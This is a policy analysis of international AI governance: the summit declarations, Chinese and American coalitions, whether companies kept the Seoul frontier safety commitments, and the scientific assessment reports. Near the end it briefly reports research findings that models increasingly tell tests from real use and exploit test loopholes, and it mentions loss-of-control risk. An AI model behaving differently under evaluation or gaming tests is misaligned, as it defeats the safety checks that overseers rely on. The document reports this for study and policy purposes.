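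Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. Its two objections to the Paris statement apply even more strongly to the New Delhi text, which does not discuss global governance and has only two brief references to security. Perhaps British officials preferred silence on governance to a vague passage about it. They may also have seen little point in refusing once the United States had signed. The two countries have made the same choice at every summit. This fits the suspicion that Britain follows its ally, but does not prove it.

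### Two readings of the New Delhi list

Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. She told AFP that such wide support, especially from the United States, which had not signed in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public.

Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India sees the same list as a success for developing countries. She thinks it shows that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major international discussion about technology, and that those terms "can command broad international assent". Governments endorsed a framework built around access to AI, skills and economic development, and most of them care more about these than about the behaviour of a few American and Chinese companies.

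There is good evidence that governments themselves want the development agenda India promoted. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in written consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that most other groups put safety first.

But endorsing the declaration committed governments to very little of that agenda. They only "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for sharing computing power, data and other resources. By Singh's figures, 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter. Well over half of the declaration's supporters therefore did not endorse one of its main development initiatives, even though it was voluntary and non-binding. This weakens Singh's reading more than Kak's, because far fewer governments agreed on what to do than on what to discuss.

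Kak's argument also has a gap, because industry can accept a text it did not write, and the public evidence on the negotiations does not show companies removing stronger language. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was more hopeful than Kak. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" because governments could build on them to make binding laws.

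### Breadth against depth

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described the underlying problem in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought, because states usually comply with their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which agreements to make. If states mostly sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, compliance will be high but will reveal almost nothing about whether the agreements work.

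An agreement's depth can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger gains, but they also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement. The New Delhi Declaration, in which governments mostly take note of voluntary initiatives, is very shallow by this measure.

A simple example shows what a host gives up by seeking more signatures. Suppose ten states are deciding whether to sign a text whose strictness ranges from 1 to 10. The first state will accept a strictness of at most 1, the second at most 2, and so on up to the tenth. A text of strictness *s* then gets 11 − *s* signatures. If every signatory does what the text requires, the total effect is *s*(11 − *s*).

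At strictness 1, all ten states sign and the total effect is 10. At strictness 10, only one state signs and the effect is again 10. The effect is largest, at 30, when strictness is 5 and six states sign, or when strictness is 6 and five sign. A host who wanted the largest effect would therefore accept losing four or five states.

The unanimous text looks even worse under the argument of Downs and his colleagues. Suppose every state would have met strictness 1 without an agreement. Only strictness above 1 then counts, so the effect becomes (*s* − 1)(11 − *s*). The text that all ten states sign has an effect of zero, even though every state complies. The best choice is a strictness of 6, which gets five signatures and has an effect of 25.

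India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters there was already "huge consensus" on the declaration and "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it, according to Common Dreams. In the example, a host with India's aim picks a strictness of 1.

There are still reasons to want a long list of signatories. Shallow agreements can bring governments into a process that becomes stricter later, as Russell hopes, and countries that had no say in a text may be less willing to accept rules that grow out of it. The example leaves out these later effects and treats strictness as a single scale, although hosts can also make a text easier to accept by narrowing its subject. RUSI recommended this after Paris, arguing that the United States could more easily join a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models than one that also covered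 diversity, inclusion and wider social harms.

### Why the number of signatures misleads

The example also treats all ten states as equally important, which they are not for frontier AI. Suppose instead that two of them hold 75% and 15% of the computing power, roughly the American and Chinese shares in the UN estimate cited earlier, and that the other eight hold 1.25% each.

If six of the other states sign a text of strictness 5 but the two large states refuse, the text covers 7.5% of the computing power. A text of strictness 9 that only the two large states are willing to accept covers 90%. The text with six signatures leaves out nearly all of the activity that a frontier agreement would need to change, even though it looks like the greater diplomatic success.

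Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, more than twice as many as signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the absence of the United States, home to most of the leading developers, weakened it. Only ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration, but they included the United States and Britain.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of influence. Governments with no frontier developers can still control access to their markets, supply essential parts for chips, or regulate how companies use models in their territory. An American signature has little effect if the US government then asks nothing of American companies. For a promise about skills or hospital software, the number of countries that sign may be the right measure.

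### What four summits cannot prove

Four meetings are too few to show whether the texts became weaker because more countries joined, particularly since so much else changed between Seoul and Paris. France took over as host with different priorities and a much longer guest list, and Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. Any of these could explain the fall in references to safety.

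The same pattern could arise because a host weakened a text to get many signatures, or because a host with little interest in safety wrote one that happened to be easy to sign. Vaishnaw's remark shows that India wanted a long list of signatories in the final days, when the text already had wide support, but it does not show why officials chose the original wording.

Paris is also an exception to the simplest version of the trade-off, in which weaker language attracts more countries. Its statement had much less about frontier risks than the Seoul texts, yet neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The US government probably cared about which subjects the text covered as well as how demanding it was. The same administration refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi, so the change of president cannot explain that reversal. But the host, the wording and the deal with India all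 changed between the two decisions.

Drafts are better evidence than final texts because they show what negotiators removed. The draft of the Paris statement that the Council of the European Union circulated three days before the summit had the same six references to "safe" or "safety" as the final version, so the last round of bargaining did not remove the safety language. Earlier drafts would be needed to tell whether other delegations had negotiated more safety language away or France had never proposed it. One of the few differences between the two versions is that governments work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" in the draft but only take note of discussions elsewhere in the final text.

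### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While the summit declarations gained supporters, the two leading AI powers were building their own groups. China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members.

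*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the organisation's founding agreement as a treaty, which the summit series has never produced. A treaty gives the organisation a legal basis that does not depend on finding a new host each year, but it can commit members to as little as a declaration does. Xinhua reported that the members aim to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentioned no limits on what frontier developers may do.

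President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as China's answer to a call from the Global South, in remarks reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. China has supported the broad summit texts, the UN's work and its own organisation, whereas the United States rejects global governance in principle.

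Experts at the July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a clear commitment. Some suggested that Chinese companies had helped other countries more by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises.

Membership has grown since then. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to the independent writer Mchunu's account of the briefing, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry's spokesman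 said that China would focus on getting the organisation running and giving developing countries practical help.

### Pax Silica

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, has a narrower purpose. The State Department launched the partnership in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, the metals used in many electronic components. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the EU, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

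Pax Silica has little money for an initiative of its size. The State Department expects to fund three projects with between $1 million and $50 million each. It will begin with a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, which Panama's ports and customs authorities will test first. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what the partnership had to offer without a public plan. They said many members wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

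The two groups have not fully divided AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp, as some participants feared they would. Kazakhstan, which had already signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation three weeks later. It is sensible for a country without frontier developers to belong to every group that might offer technology or investment, as long as none makes it choose.

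### Direct talks between the United States and China

The two governments have also begun to discuss AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

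Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

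An agreement between these two governments could cover most of the world's frontier AI. For now, outsiders have little more than each side's description of what was discussed, which is less than they have for any of the summit declarations. The incident channel is the most concrete step, because officials will either use it in an emergency or not. It is also close to what participants in the July discussion had asked for. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the US and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to misuse of a model that anyone can download.

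## Company safety commitments and how far they were kept

Companies made the most detailed promises of the summit series. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025). The twenty signatories come from the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates.

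### The eight clauses

The AGORA copy of the commitments has eight numbered clauses. In clause I, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what a model can do, how people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They would also take account of tests by independent evaluators and their own governments.

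In Clause II, each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to monitor how close its models came to those thresholds. It also promised to explain how it chose them and give specific examples. The thresholds were meant to align with international agreements, but governments were slow to develop the shared thresholds they had promised at Seoul, and companies set their own.

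In clause III, companies promised to explain how they would keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

Clause IV contains the strongest promise. Companies would continue with a model that had reached a threshold only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model if no safeguard could achieve this. The clause makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue with such models.

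The other four clauses are less demanding. Companies promised to keep improving their methods (V), to give people the responsibility and resources to do the work (VI), and to report publicly on their progress (VII). They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share more with their own governments. In clause VIII, they promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", help to assess the risks and check compliance, so a company can keep that promise by stating that no outsiders are involved.

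Only the safety framework had a deadline, which was the Paris summit. The introduction to the commitments lets companies change their approach to any of the eight clauses, including the promise to stop in clause IV, if they publish their reasons. Read literally, this means a company could drop that promise and still comply.

### Following one threshold through

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how clauses II to IV work in practice. METR quotes the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons from the framework's second version.

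OpenAI set two levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background in the subject meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete every step of making a dangerous biological agent without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

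To apply the High threshold, OpenAI has to compare what novices can do with the model and without it. It defines "without" as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Suppose novices would succeed in 1% of attempts with the 2021 tools, 3% with rival AI models already on the market, and 4% with OpenAI's new model. The new model would then add three percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only one over the market. OpenAI's fixed baseline keeps small increases from being overlooked as they add up. If every developer used the market as its baseline instead, each new model could add one point to the last, and no company would ever report a large increase, although the total risk kept rising.

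Clause II also requires companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. METR gives the example of OpenAI, which judged that its deep research tool, before it added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to apply security controls while developing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

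The promise is least precise at this last step, because OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk is sufficiently small. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scenarios behind the thresholds, but the company's leaders can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and its index grades nine developers. Outsiders can see OpenAI's thresholds and what it promised to do when a model crosses them, but they must rely largely on the company to say when that has happened.

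Other companies set their thresholds differently, so the same model could reach one company's threshold but not another's. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, refers in its threshold to a person with only introductory biology experience, whereas Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" from groups with low to medium resources.

### Who published a framework

In December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two had partly done so. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs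 on its devices.

The count does not seem to have changed since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six companies and also mentions events of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai. On the latest evidence, twelve of the twenty companies have kept their clearest promise, though not all did so on time. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

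A framework can also lack elements that the companies promised to include. METR recorded which of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities and which contained conditions for halting deployment and development. The table combines METR's findings with Stelling and colleagues' overall score for each framework.

| Signatory | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score |
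|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
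| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |
| IBM, Samsung | Related document only | – | – | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | No framework | – | – | – |

Only six of the twenty signatories had published all three elements by December 2025, even though clauses II and IV cover all of them.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also checked more than whether companies had published a framework in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, released just after the Paris summit. According to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. The release named Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples, although METR counts Meta and xAI among the companies with a framework. The tracker cited by ITU gave a similar result,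 rating six of the sixteen as fully compliant.

There is less evidence on whether companies do what their frameworks describe. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have implemented most of their measures, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still working on theirs. The assessment of Anthropic rests on the company's own answers to a survey, which xAI did not return.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. These figures don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because only two of the nine companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed them, and the count includes models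 released before the summit. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, but the commitments call for public reporting, so private tests would only partly fulfil them.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company got 0% for a criterion it did not mention, 25% for one it partly addressed, and 100% for one it fulfilled to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

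The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes and checks decisions). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 50% in any area.

The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analysing them, 54% for treating them and 75% for governance. The average is 54%, three times the median of the companies' actual overall scores.

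This comparison is more useful than the low scores because it does not hold AI developers to the nuclear industry's standards. At least one competitor has already written down each practice that counts towards the 54%. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Companies could fix these weaknesses without a scientific breakthrough.

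Some other gaps are harder to close. Almost no company described how it would find kinds of risk it had not already listed, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

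The authors call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and warn that low scores "may be natural" in such a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their practices. They scored what companies wrote, not whether the companies followed it or how well it worked. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, despite having promised to share such results. A careful company could also score lower than a careless one because it publishes less.

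The authors disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. One of them, Siméon Campos, the critic of the Paris summit, also led the earlier work from which they took their criteria. Both facts are also reasons for some caution about the ranking. Other assessments rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute places Google DeepMind above Meta, partly because it looks at safety research and other evidence beyond the frameworks. But the two assessments both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead and find serious gaps even in their frameworks.

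### Whether the promises survive competition

A threshold places little constraint on a company until one of its models reaches it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack skills, according to an assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite. xAI published the final framework a month later without those thresholds. METR still counts xAI as having thresholds because the final text refers to quantitative ones that the company "may utilize".

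Anthropic changed its policy more deliberately. It published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 2.2, from May 2025, still set conditions for halting both development and deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced binding unilateral commitments with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. One of the dropped commitments was to consider pausing development and deployment. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised the document four times since then.

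Anthropic's position depends on what its competitors do. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but no company offered to do so before the others. The Future of Life Institute points out that their conditions are demanding, because well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

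A serious argument supports such a condition. If Anthropic paused alone, some of its customers, staff and investors would move to less careful developers. The pause would make the world safer only if the risk added by those moves were smaller than the risk Anthropic's next model would have added. If every developer paused, nobody could move to a rival, so the pause would always reduce risk.

But Anthropic has to estimate both numbers, and it earns more money if *d* is larger. Its rivals can make the same calculation about one another, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic also had competitors when it signed clause IV in May 2024, and the clause made no exception for them.

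Anthropic probably did not technically break the Seoul commitments, since their introduction allows a signatory to change its approach if it explains itself publicly. But it gave up the kind of promise that made clause IV valuable. A pledge to stop only when everyone else stops is more like an offer to negotiate, and nobody has yet organised such talks.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These four are among the six companies that had thresholds and both halting conditions in December 2025. The other two, Microsoft and G42, are not in the institute's index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.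 That is a good reason to treat the index's grades as opinion, but it matters less for the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models. But openness does not explain why Mistral has published no framework. Meta signed the same commitments when it too was releasing its models' weights, and it wrote a framework.

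Two companies did hold back some work later in the year. According to Liu's report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore slowed down on its own, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. It probably sacrificed little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its lead.

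### From company policies to law

Legislators have since made frameworks compulsory for some developers, which may be the most lasting result of the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (quoted by METR). Developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

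This fills the largest gap in the Seoul text, whose signatories named nobody to rule on a breach. But each company still writes the rules it has to follow, and vague rules are harder to break, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less as well as a reason to publish something. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy to cover its duties under Californian and EU law. Stelling and colleagues considered the framework less comprehensive than version 2.2 of the voluntary policy. Anthropic then weakened the voluntary policy in February 2026.

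New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York and California also set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The Seoul signatories never promised to do this. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both require companies to notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of its own requiring it to notify any outside body.

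The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act vague about how. The duty currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explained that the code's "safety and security frameworks" are the documents that companies already publish under other names.

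The code has stricter content requirements than the Seoul commitments. Signatories must define measurable levels for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must always cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

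As a signatory, Mistral has to send its framework to the EU's AI Office. European officials may therefore receive a document that the public has never seen, even though Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one.

### How much of this came from Seoul

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and by May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the sixteen original signatories, had already published detailed policies. Legislators could have based their laws on those three documents without the Seoul summit.

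Of the other thirteen companies, seven later published a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The Seoul summit can account for at most these seven, and probably fewer, because companies had other reasons to write one. EU duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, and developers knew they were coming. Companies that were already planning a framework would also have been more willing to sign.

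Nvidia and Magic also published frameworks, but these are weaker evidence that signing led companies to publish. Both companies signed three days before the deadline, so they may have joined because they had a framework ready or nearly ready. MiniMax and 01.AI signed at the same time and have published no framework, which suggests that signing alone does not achieve much.

The commitments may also have influenced companies that never signed them. Chinese developers made their own domestic AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. In both, companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for security. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at Seoul. The similar wording is reasonable evidence that the Seoul text helped spread these ideas,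 but not that it changed what companies do.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not sign at Seoul, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the policy's four main risks as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These closely match the four subjects in the EU code, and DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so European rules may have influenced the policy more than the Seoul commitments did.

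DeepSeek's policy addresses a problem that many signatories avoid. Anyone can download the company's model weights, but the safeguards on its servers do not come with them. Liu reports that DeepSeek will therefore leave out those safeguards when it tests any model it plans to release openly. The policy has three tiers: L1 for models below the best open model in a given risk area, L2 for those that match or exceed it, and L3 for those that match the most advanced models of any kind. A committee of at least seven people must approve the release of any model in L2 or L3. This policy also measures risk against competitors, so the tiers move as other companies release better models, and a model in L3 today could fall to L1 in two years without becoming any less dangerous.

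The Seoul summit did more to spread safety frameworks than to invent them. It gave governments and companies an agreed list of what a framework should contain and a deadline for publishing one. Because so many developers had promised to write one voluntarily, the summit probably also made it harder for them to argue later that a legal duty to do so was impractical. But nothing in the Californian or European rules shows that legislators needed the Seoul text to act.

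### New Delhi and the White House accord

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, made at the February 2026 summit, companies promised instead to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises are useful, because governments need usage data to see how AI affects jobs, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither sets a limit on risk or would require a company to hold back a model. Much of the language testing would probably have happened anyway, because it helps developers sell to more people.

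The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is closer to the Seoul commitments and is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

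The promise of an outside auditor goes further than clause VIII, which a company can satisfy by saying it involves no outsiders. It also addresses the lack of independent oversight that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the frameworks. But companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company can promise an audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to make it meaningful.

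The accord covers fewer developers than the Seoul commitments. Its six signatories are all American, and five of them had also signed the Seoul text under their own names. Mistral, Z.ai and the other companies that never published a framework did not sign the accord.

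## Joint scientific reports and joint testing

Governments depend heavily on AI companies for information about the risks of frontier AI. They have tried to reduce that dependence by having scientists from many countries assess the published evidence together and by having national AI safety institutes test models together.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The International AI Safety Report is the scientific review that governments asked for at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Yoshua Bengio founded.

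*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, reviews existing research and includes no new experiments. A team of more than 30 people writes it under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

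The writers decide which comments to accept. A nominated expert can object to a sentence but cannot remove it, whereas governments approve the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line. The tradeoff is that no government has to accept the report's conclusions. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct technical mistakes, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. The writers' final say is the main protection against that interest influencing the text.

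### What the 2026 edition found

The report is organised around an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives, so a government may choose a policy that does not work if it acts early, or act too late if it waits.

The evidence is strongest for harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both they and state-linked attackers use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that can carry out a series of actions by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence is less clear on how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. However, Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds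 novices back.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant skills. Early studies showed no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. This finding has the most direct consequences for the companies' safety frameworks, because a company could conclude that a model was below one of its risk thresholds when the model had only behaved differently during testing.

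The second International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it quickly went out of date. The report said that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A study cited by the UN's Scientific Panel found that the length of software tasks the leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which is growth of 3.3 to 8 times a year. A figure in an annual report can therefore be badly out of date before the next edition, so Bengio's team published two interim updates between the first and second editions.

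### Which governments backed it

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated experts to the advisory panel. The countries include China, India, Britain, France, Kenya and Rwanda, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which had backed the previous edition, did not explain the change.

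The loss was small in practice, since many of the writers work at American universities and the leading American companies reviewed the draft. It matters more politically, because the United States has the most frontier developers and its government can now treat the findings as other people's work.

Backing the report commits a government to very little. India nominated an expert, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword in which he called safety and security "critical priorities". Later that month, India published a summit declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

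### The UN's Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal link to governments. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join it, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members are 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The members' three-year term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, but the panel is a standing body.

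The United States opposed the panel too. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as Euronews (2026) reported. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on it in a personal capacity.

The members had about three months to write their first report. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue, where the panel must present its work each year. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

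It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The General Assembly excluded military uses from the panel's remit, so the members left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks.

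Many of the findings concern countries that use AI without building it. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Language is a more immediate problem. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

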